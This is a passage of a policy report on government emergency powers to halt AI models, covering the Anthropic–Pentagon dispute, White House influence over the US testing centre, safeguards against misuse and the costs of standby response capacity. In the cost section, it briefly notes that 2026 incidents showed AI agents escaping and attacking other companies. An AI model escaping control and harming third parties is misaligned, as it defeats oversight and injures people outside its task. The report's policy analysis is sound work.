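H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security halt a model. The president appoints the secretary and can dismiss them, so even legislators who trust the current officials have to consider how later ones would use the power. The US government's other disputes with Anthropic show what could go wrong.

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, but the two sides later disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. After negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the designation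 restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work.

The Pentagon relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The trade association CCIA objected that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk (CCIA, 2026, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*). Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

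The rulings do not establish that the June halt was also retaliation. The government issued that order after a warning from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, and lifted it within three weeks. But a company that is suing the government cannot easily tell an honest emergency order from a hostile one, and neither can the public if the reasons are secret. The disputes also show that a government with overlapping powers can lose in court over one and keep the restriction under another. The courts were also slow. Anthropic sued before the June order, so the two rulings took at least 10 and 15 weeks.

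A developer could also misuse the power by exaggerating a flaw in a competitor's model and reporting it to officials just before an important launch. The government should still accept warnings from competitors, who are often best able to find such flaws. It can reduce the risk by recording who sent the warning and what they stand to gain, and by having someone other than the sender reproduce the flaw.

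### The US centre's line to the White House

That "someone else" would ideally be an institute whose findings neither politicians nor companies can change. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the US centre's staff now report informally to a White House office. ABC News published the AP's report on 8 November 2026. Critics feared that the White House might politicise decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons, or that findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. The report gave no example of either happening.

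The White House had been getting more involved with the centre for some time. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre.

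A White House official told The Information that coordination problems were the reason for the changes. When the Associated Press asked about the centre, the White House did not answer specific questions. It said that President Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks. Supporters of the closer relationship say it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. It could also speed up a response, because findings would pass through fewer officials before reaching someone who could act.

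An institute can keep most of that speed without giving up control of its findings. It could send each finding to the White House and the regulator at the same time, and give an inspector or court a copy that nobody in the White House can edit. Officials could still reject the finding, but they would have to record why. A fixed term for the director and a separate budget would also help. These protections matter outside the United States too, since the British institute and the EU AI Office are also part of the executive.

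### Rules that suit the companies

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery, when a regulator that depends on companies for information, staff and technical advice gradually adopts their view of what is reasonable. The US aviation regulator delegated much of the Boeing 737 MAX's safety certification to Boeing employees before two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

American AI policy gives companies similar influence. Under September's voluntary accord, Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. Anthropic's leaked bill would let developers choose their own evaluators, and several companies are helping to draft the jailbreak severity scale that could influence future halts. None of this proves regulatory capture. The developers understand the systems best, and Anthropic's bill would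 also bind Anthropic. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support, which may benefit the public as well as OpenAI.

A useful test of a company's proposal is whether it would make acting against that company harder. For a proposal from a large developer, a rule that lets large developers select their own evaluators fails this test, but a revenue threshold that exempts small companies passes because it puts the burden on large developers.

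Regulatory capture is hard to see in an emergency because it usually results in inaction. The legal scholars David Pozen and Kim Lane Scheppele call a leader's failure to protect the public "executive underreach", and their pandemic examples were the presidents of Brazil and the United States. Most legal safeguards protect companies from wrongful orders but don't address a regulator's failure to issue a necessary order. An AI regulator should therefore also record its reasons when it decides not to act on a credible warning, and a second body should be able to read those decisions and reopen a case.

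### What each safeguard protects and how long it takes

A safeguard adds little delay if it can come after the order is issued. The table uses illustrative times and assumes the first order lasts 72 hours.

| Safeguard | What it mainly prevents | Time needed before the order | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Pretexts and use beyond the stated purpose | 30 minutes for a short statement | Full reasons within 24 hours |
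| Two-agency approval | A grudge or mistake by one official | Up to 1 hour | Confirmation within 24 hours if the second agency cannot be reached |
| Sunset clause | Refusal to give the power up | None | The order ends after 72 hours unless a court extends it |
| Fast court | Use against opponents or without legal grounds | None, or 2 days if the hearing comes first | A hearing before the 72 hours end |
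| Reports to the legislature | Repeated misuse, and failure to act | None | A report within 7 days, and a yearly review |
| Independent technical finding | Invented threats, and capture | None beyond the first check, or 72 hours for a full finding | A full finding before any extension |
| Compensation for wrongful halts | Careless or hostile orders against a company | None | Payment after a court rules the order unlawful |
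| Penalties for bad faith | False evidence from officials or competitors | None | An investigation after the emergency |

In the earlier example of a four-day attack, a full technical finding followed by a two-day hearing would take 120 hours, so the attack would end a day before the order was issued. If officials write the short statement while they wait for the second agency, the checks before the order take at most one hour, during which about 1% of the damage would occur. Other checks, including the full finding and the hearing, can wait until the model has stopped.

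Written reasons for an emergency order help only if someone reads them. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* studied the formal notices governments give when they suspend some treaty rights. The notices helped limit abuse in stable democracies, but not always in countries where democracy was already declining. The reasons should be short and name the danger, the evidence and the function to be stopped, so that a later attempt to use the order for something else is easy to spot.

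Approval by a second agency works best if the agencies have different bosses. Two secretaries who answer to the same president may both give way to pressure, so a career official with a fixed term would be a better second signatory. Both agencies must also be reachable at night. If one official in each agency answers 80% of the time, both will answer only 64% of the time. Adding two deputies in each agency raises the figure to 98.4%. Allowing the second agency to confirm afterwards would cover the remaining cases.

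Some evidence also suggests that a difficult approval step can backfire. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second legislative chamber had to approve them. Governments may have skipped a step they found too slow, although the study cannot establish this. Serbia's constitution required parliament to confirm the state of emergency in 2020, but the government banned gatherings of more than 100 people and then argued that parliament could not meet.

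A sunset clause avoids the Serbian problem because the order ends if nobody acts. But a necessary order could also lapse. In Kentucky, a governor's disaster orders now expire after 30 days unless the legislature extends them, and the legislature meets for only part of the year. A court that is always on call is better suited than a legislature to deciding whether to extend a 72-hour order. The law must also stop officials from issuing one short order after another, for instance by requiring a judge's approval for any second order against the same model within 30 days.

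The clause should cover companies' promises as well as government orders. Bjørnskov and Voigt recommend that laws passed during an emergency lapse when it ends. But Anthropic's June commitments outlasted the export controls and extend to future models. A government that wants lasting commitments from a company should ask for them after the halt has ended, when the company can refuse without losing its product.

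A court protects companies only if it is independent and the government obeys it. In *Constitutional Courts in States of Emergency*, Gárdos-Orosz compared Hungary, Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. All four constitutions kept judicial review in place during emergencies, but its effect varied considerably. Courts can also restrain governments too much. According to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*, some forced governments to withdraw useful quarantine and testing rules. A judge who hears an AI case within three days will need technical advice from someone who is not being paid by the developer or the government for the case.

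Customers should also be able to go to this court. A developer may prefer to settle quietly with a government that can halt its next model, but a hospital or software company that has lost a service has less reason to stay silent. Legion LegalTech, for example, sued over the June order as a customer.

Reports to the legislature are too slow to correct a single order, but they can reveal a pattern, such as ten lawful halts that all fell on companies that had criticised the president. The reports should therefore list the credible warnings that led to no action alongside those that led to a halt, so legislators can compare how the regulator treated similar cases.

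The government should treat an emergency order as wrongful, and pay compensation, only when officials broke the law or ignored the evidence they had, not when they made a reasonable decision that turned out to be wrong. The body in the earlier false-alarm example would declare 20 false emergencies a year. If each led to a three-day halt costing $60 million, compensating for all of them would cost $1.2 billion a year, and officials would soon stop issuing orders.

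Penalties need to distinguish dishonesty from honest mistakes. An official who fears prosecution for an honest mistake would wait for certainty, which would defeat the purpose of emergency powers. Penalties could apply to an official who invents evidence, a competitor that knowingly sends a false warning, or a developer that hides records. Dishonesty is hard to prove, so enforcing these penalties depends on the decision log and on preserving the original logs.

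### Would it be safer to have no power?

The simplest way to prevent misuse of emergency powers is to grant them to nobody. The usual objection is that a government facing an emergency will act anyway, using a law written for another purpose. The June order, for example, relied on export controls.

Grogan describes how governments in the pandemic stretched old health laws, such as Nepal's Infectious Diseases Act of 1964, to justify sweeping powers of detention, quarantine and lockdown. Ní Aoláin (2022), in *Exceptionality*, treats the reuse of counter-terrorism and security powers as a separate category. Israel, for instance, authorised its security service to track the location of infected people, until the Supreme Court ruled in April 2020 that this required legislation. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments used ordinary decrees as a substitute for declaring emergencies. Among democracies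 with weak decree powers, 79% declared a state of emergency, compared with 41% to 60% of those with strong ones. Earlier research by Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries without a constitutional emergency clause declared emergencies more often than countries with one.

This evidence shows that governments often act even when they lack the legal power, but not that granting the power makes them behave better. Hungary, Chile and Estonia all misused powers that their laws provided for emergencies. Only about one in ten constitutions has no emergency clause, and the countries without one may differ from the rest in other ways. Japan's constitution has none, and in the spring of 2020 its government mostly asked people and businesses to comply instead of ordering them to. Good safeguards on paper are not enough to prevent misuse either. According to a 2020 essay on Verfassungsblog, a legal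 blog, Mexico has declared a state of emergency only once under its present constitution, in 1942, while Egypt has spent long periods in one despite its safeguards.

The reply is therefore convincing only if the new power is narrow and affects how officials use the old powers. Bjørnskov and colleagues found more unlawful emergencies where constitutions listed more grounds for declaring one. If officials can use the old powers as before, a government that dislikes the 72-hour limit can go back to export controls, just as the Pentagon kept its restrictions on Anthropic under a second designation after a judge rejected the first.

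A legislature could require the same time limit, written reasons and court hearing for any order that halts an AI model, whichever law officials use to issue it. This would be safer than making the new law the only way to halt a model, which would be dangerous if the law had a gap like the exclusion for tests in H.R. 9917.

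## What standby capacity costs and when it pays

Powers, contracts and reservists cost money even in years without an emergency, and safeguards against misuse add to the cost. Whether the spending is worthwhile depends on how often there are crises that the institute or regulator could shorten, and on how much harm a faster response would prevent. Nobody has good figures for either, but it is simple to calculate how likely a crisis must be to justify a given budget.

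### Five kinds of cost

Only some of the costs appear in the body's own accounts:

- Running costs include salaries, security clearances, secure premises and payments to suppliers. The 5.25 people needed to staff one post at all hours would cost about $1.3 million a year at $250,000 each.
- Specialists who train for a crisis are not doing their usual work. Forty reservists who train four days a year cost the government about £106,000 at £660 a day. To employers who pay them £2 million a year, the same 160 days are worth almost £1.5 million.
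- Skills and contacts decay, so the body has to keep paying to renew them.
- False alarms interrupt services that people rely on. Developers and their customers bear most of this cost.
- Uncertainty makes businesses spend money on protection. A hospital that fears a sudden halt may pay for a second AI service that it rarely uses, and a developer may delay a launch.

Claude Fable 5's customers found in June that some of this uncertainty already exists. A law with published triggers and time limits could make halts more predictable, so only the uncertainty the law adds should count against it.

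### What the existing bodies have to spend

Britain's AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million per financial year, roughly $80 million to $90 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the further £120 million promised in October but gives no time period. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the US centre's budget at $11.0 million, slightly above the ABC News figure, and shows that the administration asked Congress to raise it to $28.0 million for fiscal year 2027. The House's draft budget gives NIST's laboratories as a whole slightly less than the administration requested, so the centre may not get the full increase.

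Staff numbers for the EU AI Office are easier to find than budget figures. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the office's funding at €46.5 million, which may not be an annual figure, compared with £100 million for the British institute at its start. The office has more than 140 staff, including more than 40 working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Covering four posts around the clock would take 21 people, more than half of that unit.

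Limits on staff and money have hampered enforcement of the EU's AI Act, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Recent job advertisements offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, so standby staff, if the EU AI Office could hire them, would cost less in Brussels than in Washington.

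### The economics of spare vaccine capacity

Economists have worked out the case for paying in advance most fully for vaccine factories. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, asked whether the world should build spare capacity now or wait until the next pandemic begins.

The chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 is about 1% a year, according to one estimate. The estimate of how often an epidemic becomes large is based on earlier research on 476 significant epidemics since 1600, of which 271 have data on both deaths and duration. The estimate of how often epidemics of any size occur now is based on only the most recent 20 years of data.

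They then estimated the losses by valuing each death at $1.3 million, a world average, and using five past epidemics to estimate lost economic output. They assumed that lost schooling rises in proportion to lost output. On these assumptions, the world would lose an average of $712 billion a year to pandemics, with deaths making up 73% of the total.

A proposed programme to build vaccine production capacity before a pandemic would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards. With some extra capacity added during the pandemic, factories could make enough vaccine for 70% of the world's population within six months, less than half the time it would take if investment began only when the pandemic did. The programme's net present value (benefits minus costs, with future amounts discounted by 4% a year) is $735 billion, over $500 billion more than that of waiting for a pandemic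 before investing. The United States would gain $61 billion even if it acted alone.

At a 4% rate, $60 billion up front is equivalent to $2.4 billion a year, so the programme costs about $7.4 billion a year, or 1% of the expected losses. The case for it therefore holds even if the assumptions are far off. Halving the assumed chance of a pandemic cuts the expected losses to $356 billion a year, while a discount rate of 2% raises them to $2.1 trillion.

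Glennerster and colleagues compared their programme with a government that invests as fast as it can once a pandemic starts, rather than with one that does nothing. An AI body should likewise claim credit only for the time it saves compared with an improvised response, which can be quick. The June order, for example, took about a day.

The study also explains why companies and governments spend too little on preparation. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, although in early 2021 the capacity to make one course a year was worth about $5,800 to society. An AI developer that keeps a well-tested shutdown system also receives only part of the benefit, since much of it goes to people its AI might have harmed. Similarly, a country that builds vaccine capacity early competes less for doses later, which helps other countries and tempts them to let it pay. An American body that can quickly halt an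 American model would also protect German hospitals at no cost to Germany.

### Why AI has no comparable loss data

No one can repeat this calculation for AI because there is no long record of AI disasters from which to estimate their frequency or size. The incidents of 2026 show that agents can escape and attack other companies, but not how often such an attack would grow into a national emergency.

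A longer record might not help much, because AI models change every few months and losses caused by the agents of 2024 are a poor guide to losses caused by those of 2027. The relative sizes of epidemics, by contrast, have stayed fairly stable for four centuries.

Losses from the rarest events are the hardest to estimate. Even with data on 271 epidemics, researchers' estimates of expected pandemic losses range from $494 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, depending on the maximum pandemic size they assume. An estimate for AI would rest almost entirely on a guess about disasters that have never happened.

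### A break-even rule

A government can instead work out how likely a crisis would have to be for the capacity to be worth its cost, and then judge whether the real chance is higher. Capacity pays when:

λ × A > F + C

Here λ (lambda) is the yearly chance of a crisis that the body could shorten, A is the loss averted in such a crisis, F is the fixed yearly cost of the capacity, and C is the expected yearly cost of false alarms. The rule resembles the earlier threshold for a single halt, but it also includes the costs of years without a crisis.

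Suppose an attack has caused $100 million in losses when officials first hear of it, and total losses then double every four days:

loss by day t = $100 million × 2^(t/4)

Losses reach $400 million on day 8 and $3.2 billion on day 20. If a prepared body stops the attack on day 8 and an unprepared one on day 20, preparation averts $2.8 billion in losses. With fixed costs of $150 million a year, preparation breaks even if the chance of such an attack is 5.4% a year (150 ÷ 2,800). Adding $12 million a year for false alarms raises the break-even chance to 5.8%, or about one crisis every 17 years.

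The $150 million is deliberately high, almost twice the British institute's current yearly funding. The $12 million would cover two mistaken three-day suspensions of a single function, at the $2 million a day used earlier. Twenty such mistakes a year would cost $120 million and raise the break-even chance to 9.6%. If all 20 were full three-day halts at $60 million each, the break-even chance would be 48%. Whether the programme is worth its cost therefore depends partly on keeping first measures narrow.

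The answer is even more sensitive to how fast the losses grow:

| Losses double every | Loss averted by acting on day 8 instead of day 20 | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | $101 billion | 0.16% |
| 3 days | $9.5 billion | 1.7% |
| 4 days | $2.8 billion | 5.8% |
| 6 days | $0.76 billion | 21% |
| 8 days | $0.37 billion | 44% |
| 12 days | $0.16 billion | Just over 100% |

If losses double every 12 days, the programme justifies its cost only if there is about one crisis a year. The break-even figure for losses that double every two days is too optimistic, because an attack eventually runs out of targets. If total losses were limited to $10 billion, the break-even chance at that speed would be 1.9%. If losses doubled daily, they would reach the limit before day 8, and the body would arrive too late to prevent any of them. Standby capacity is most valuable against crises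 that grow quickly but still leave the body time to act.

The record so far is too short to show whether the yearly chance of a crisis of this kind is above the break-even 5.8%. Three years without one would rule out only a yearly chance above 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a chance above 5.8% would take about 50 years without one. Near-misses offer a rougher guide, but officials can use real cases to debate what fraction of them would otherwise become such a crisis. If ten near-misses happen each year, the programme breaks even when that fraction is about one in 170.

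Estimates of what standby capacity is worth should count only crises that the institute or regulator could have shortened. The attack on Hugging Face would not count for a body that depended on OpenAI's report, but it might count for one with a right to see internal alerts.

### Ranking the preparations

The costs below are for a hypothetical national body that deals with five developers and pays $250,000 per employee. The usefulness ratings are judgements informed by the pilot that rated government capabilities across many AI scenarios. The rows run from lowest to highest cost.

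| Preparation | Yearly cost to the body | Usefulness across scenarios | Use in daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency money | $0.2 million: 4% interest on a $5 million fund | Moderate: helps only if there is something to buy | Low |
| Rehearsed procedures | $0.6 million: two planners and 120 staff days | High: every response needs contacts and decisions | Moderate: minor incidents follow the same steps |
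| Legal authority | $1.0 million: four lawyers | Narrow, but sometimes decisive | Moderate for demanding records, low for halt orders |
| Access agreements | $1.5 million: four staff and secure premises | High, for developers that have signed | High: routine tests use the same channels |
| Reserve staff | $2.6 million: 40 reservists, three coordinators and a permanent shift leader at all hours | Moderate to high: most useful after the first few days | Moderate: reservists can test models on training days |

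The total is about $6 million a year, which is 7% of the British institute's funding but more than half of the US centre's. The $5 million fund looks more expensive in the first year because the government has to provide the whole sum then. Legal authority is the most expensive of the five if its cost includes the $12 million for false alarms. It looks cheap only because other people bear most of that cost.

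A small programme like this would probably save less time than one costing $150 million, but the first days saved are worth the most. In the example, acting on day 16 instead of day 20 averts $1.6 billion in losses. Moving from day 16 to day 12 averts another $800 million, and moving from day 12 to day 8 averts only $400 million more. If the $6 million programme saves four days and causes the same false alarms, its break-even chance is 1.1%. Spending the other $144 million would avert a further $1.2 billion, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 12%.

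Daily use lowers the real cost further, because the body would pay for some of the same people and systems anyway. Mengesha and colleagues distinguish detection, verification and monitoring, which governments have a reason to use before anything fails, from containment and repair, which become useful only afterwards. Access agreements and analysts belong mostly to the first group, so ordinary work keeps them in practice. A halt order belongs to the second, and officials may go years without issuing one. The researchers also suggest starting with an inexpensive check of the working relationships with developers, software suppliers and allied regulators that a response would depend on.

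### Invented emergencies, prevention and open-weight models

A standby body has a reason to find emergencies, because a quiet year can make its budget look wasteful. Governments declared COVID-19 emergencies more readily when doing so gave them more power, which suggests that this worry is reasonable, although the finding is about heads of government, not technical agencies. Officials also face pressure not to act, since mistakenly halting a popular service could end their careers. A legislature can weaken both pressures by judging the body on its test results and daily work. The number of emergencies it declares should not affect its budget.

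A stronger argument is that prevention should be funded first. Better-defended hospitals suffer fewer attacks, whichever AI model the attacker uses. Britain's October package includes £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Together, these sums exceed the new money for the AI Security Institute.

Prevention and standby capacity partly replace each other, so a government should not simply add up their benefits. If the yearly chance of the crisis in the example is 10%, the $150 million programme averts an average of $280 million in losses a year, well above its full cost of $162 million. If prevention halves that chance to 5%, the programme averts only $140 million a year and no longer pays for itself. The $6 million version would still avert $80 million a year at a cost of $18 million, including false alarms, so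 it is worthwhile even alongside good prevention. It also covers attacks that nobody thought to prevent.

Halt orders do little against open-weight models. If half of all AI crises involved such models and the body could do nothing about them, the break-even chance for AI crises overall would double to 11.6%. This is a good reason not to spend most of the budget on the power to halt, but a weaker argument against analysts, emergency money and rehearsed warnings, which can help hospitals defend themselves while the attacker's model keeps running. The objection would be much stronger if the most dangerous abilities regularly appeared first in open-weight models.

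### Detecting decayed readiness

Capacity can disappear between crises while the plan still lists it. The Development Innovation Lab, a research group at the University of Chicago, warned that factories able to make mRNA vaccines, a type used for COVID-19, were at risk of closure. Planning assumptions can also become outdated. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the American scenario list, which was mostly about terrorism, kept shaping the government's planning long after the threats had changed.

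Contact lists go out of date faster than one might expect. If 3% of the people on a list change jobs each month, 69% of the entries are still correct after a year. If a response depends on reaching four of those people in turn, the chance that all four entries are correct is then only 23%. Updating the list every three months keeps that chance at 69% or higher, and listing deputies improves the odds of reaching someone in each role further.

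Decay raises the break-even chance. If the capacity works only half the time, it averts half as much harm on average, and the break-even chance in the main example doubles from 5.8% to 11.6%. The body therefore needs to measure how often its preparations work. An announced exercise is a poor test because staff can prepare for it, for example by checking their passwords the day before.

Unannounced call-outs give a more honest result. On a randomly chosen date, including weekends and holidays, an inspector could:

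- telephone the published number at 3 a.m. with an invented report, and time how long the duty officer takes to reach someone who can decide
- ask a developer's night contact for a prepared set of invented logs
- tell five randomly chosen reservists to log in, open a test file and answer a question about it.

The inspector should reveal the drill before anyone warns a real hospital or suspends a service. Most of these tests take less than an hour, so the body can run one every month. Frequent testing matters because a few successes prove little. A body that responds only half the time would still pass four tests in a row about 6% of the time, but would pass 12 in a row only about once in 4,000 attempts.

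Response times do not reveal every decline in readiness. The body should also track how many reservists have worked with a current model in the past year, when it last revised its scenarios, and whether its analysis model can still read the developers' logs. Outsiders can challenge the answers. Mengesha and colleagues report that in 2026 the British government assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and, for the first time, had a red team test the assessment. The government still lacked a set of AI scenarios for this work.

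The body should report the results to the legislature, including the failures. If the same preparation keeps failing, legislators can pay to repair it or stop funding it, but they should not keep counting it as ready.
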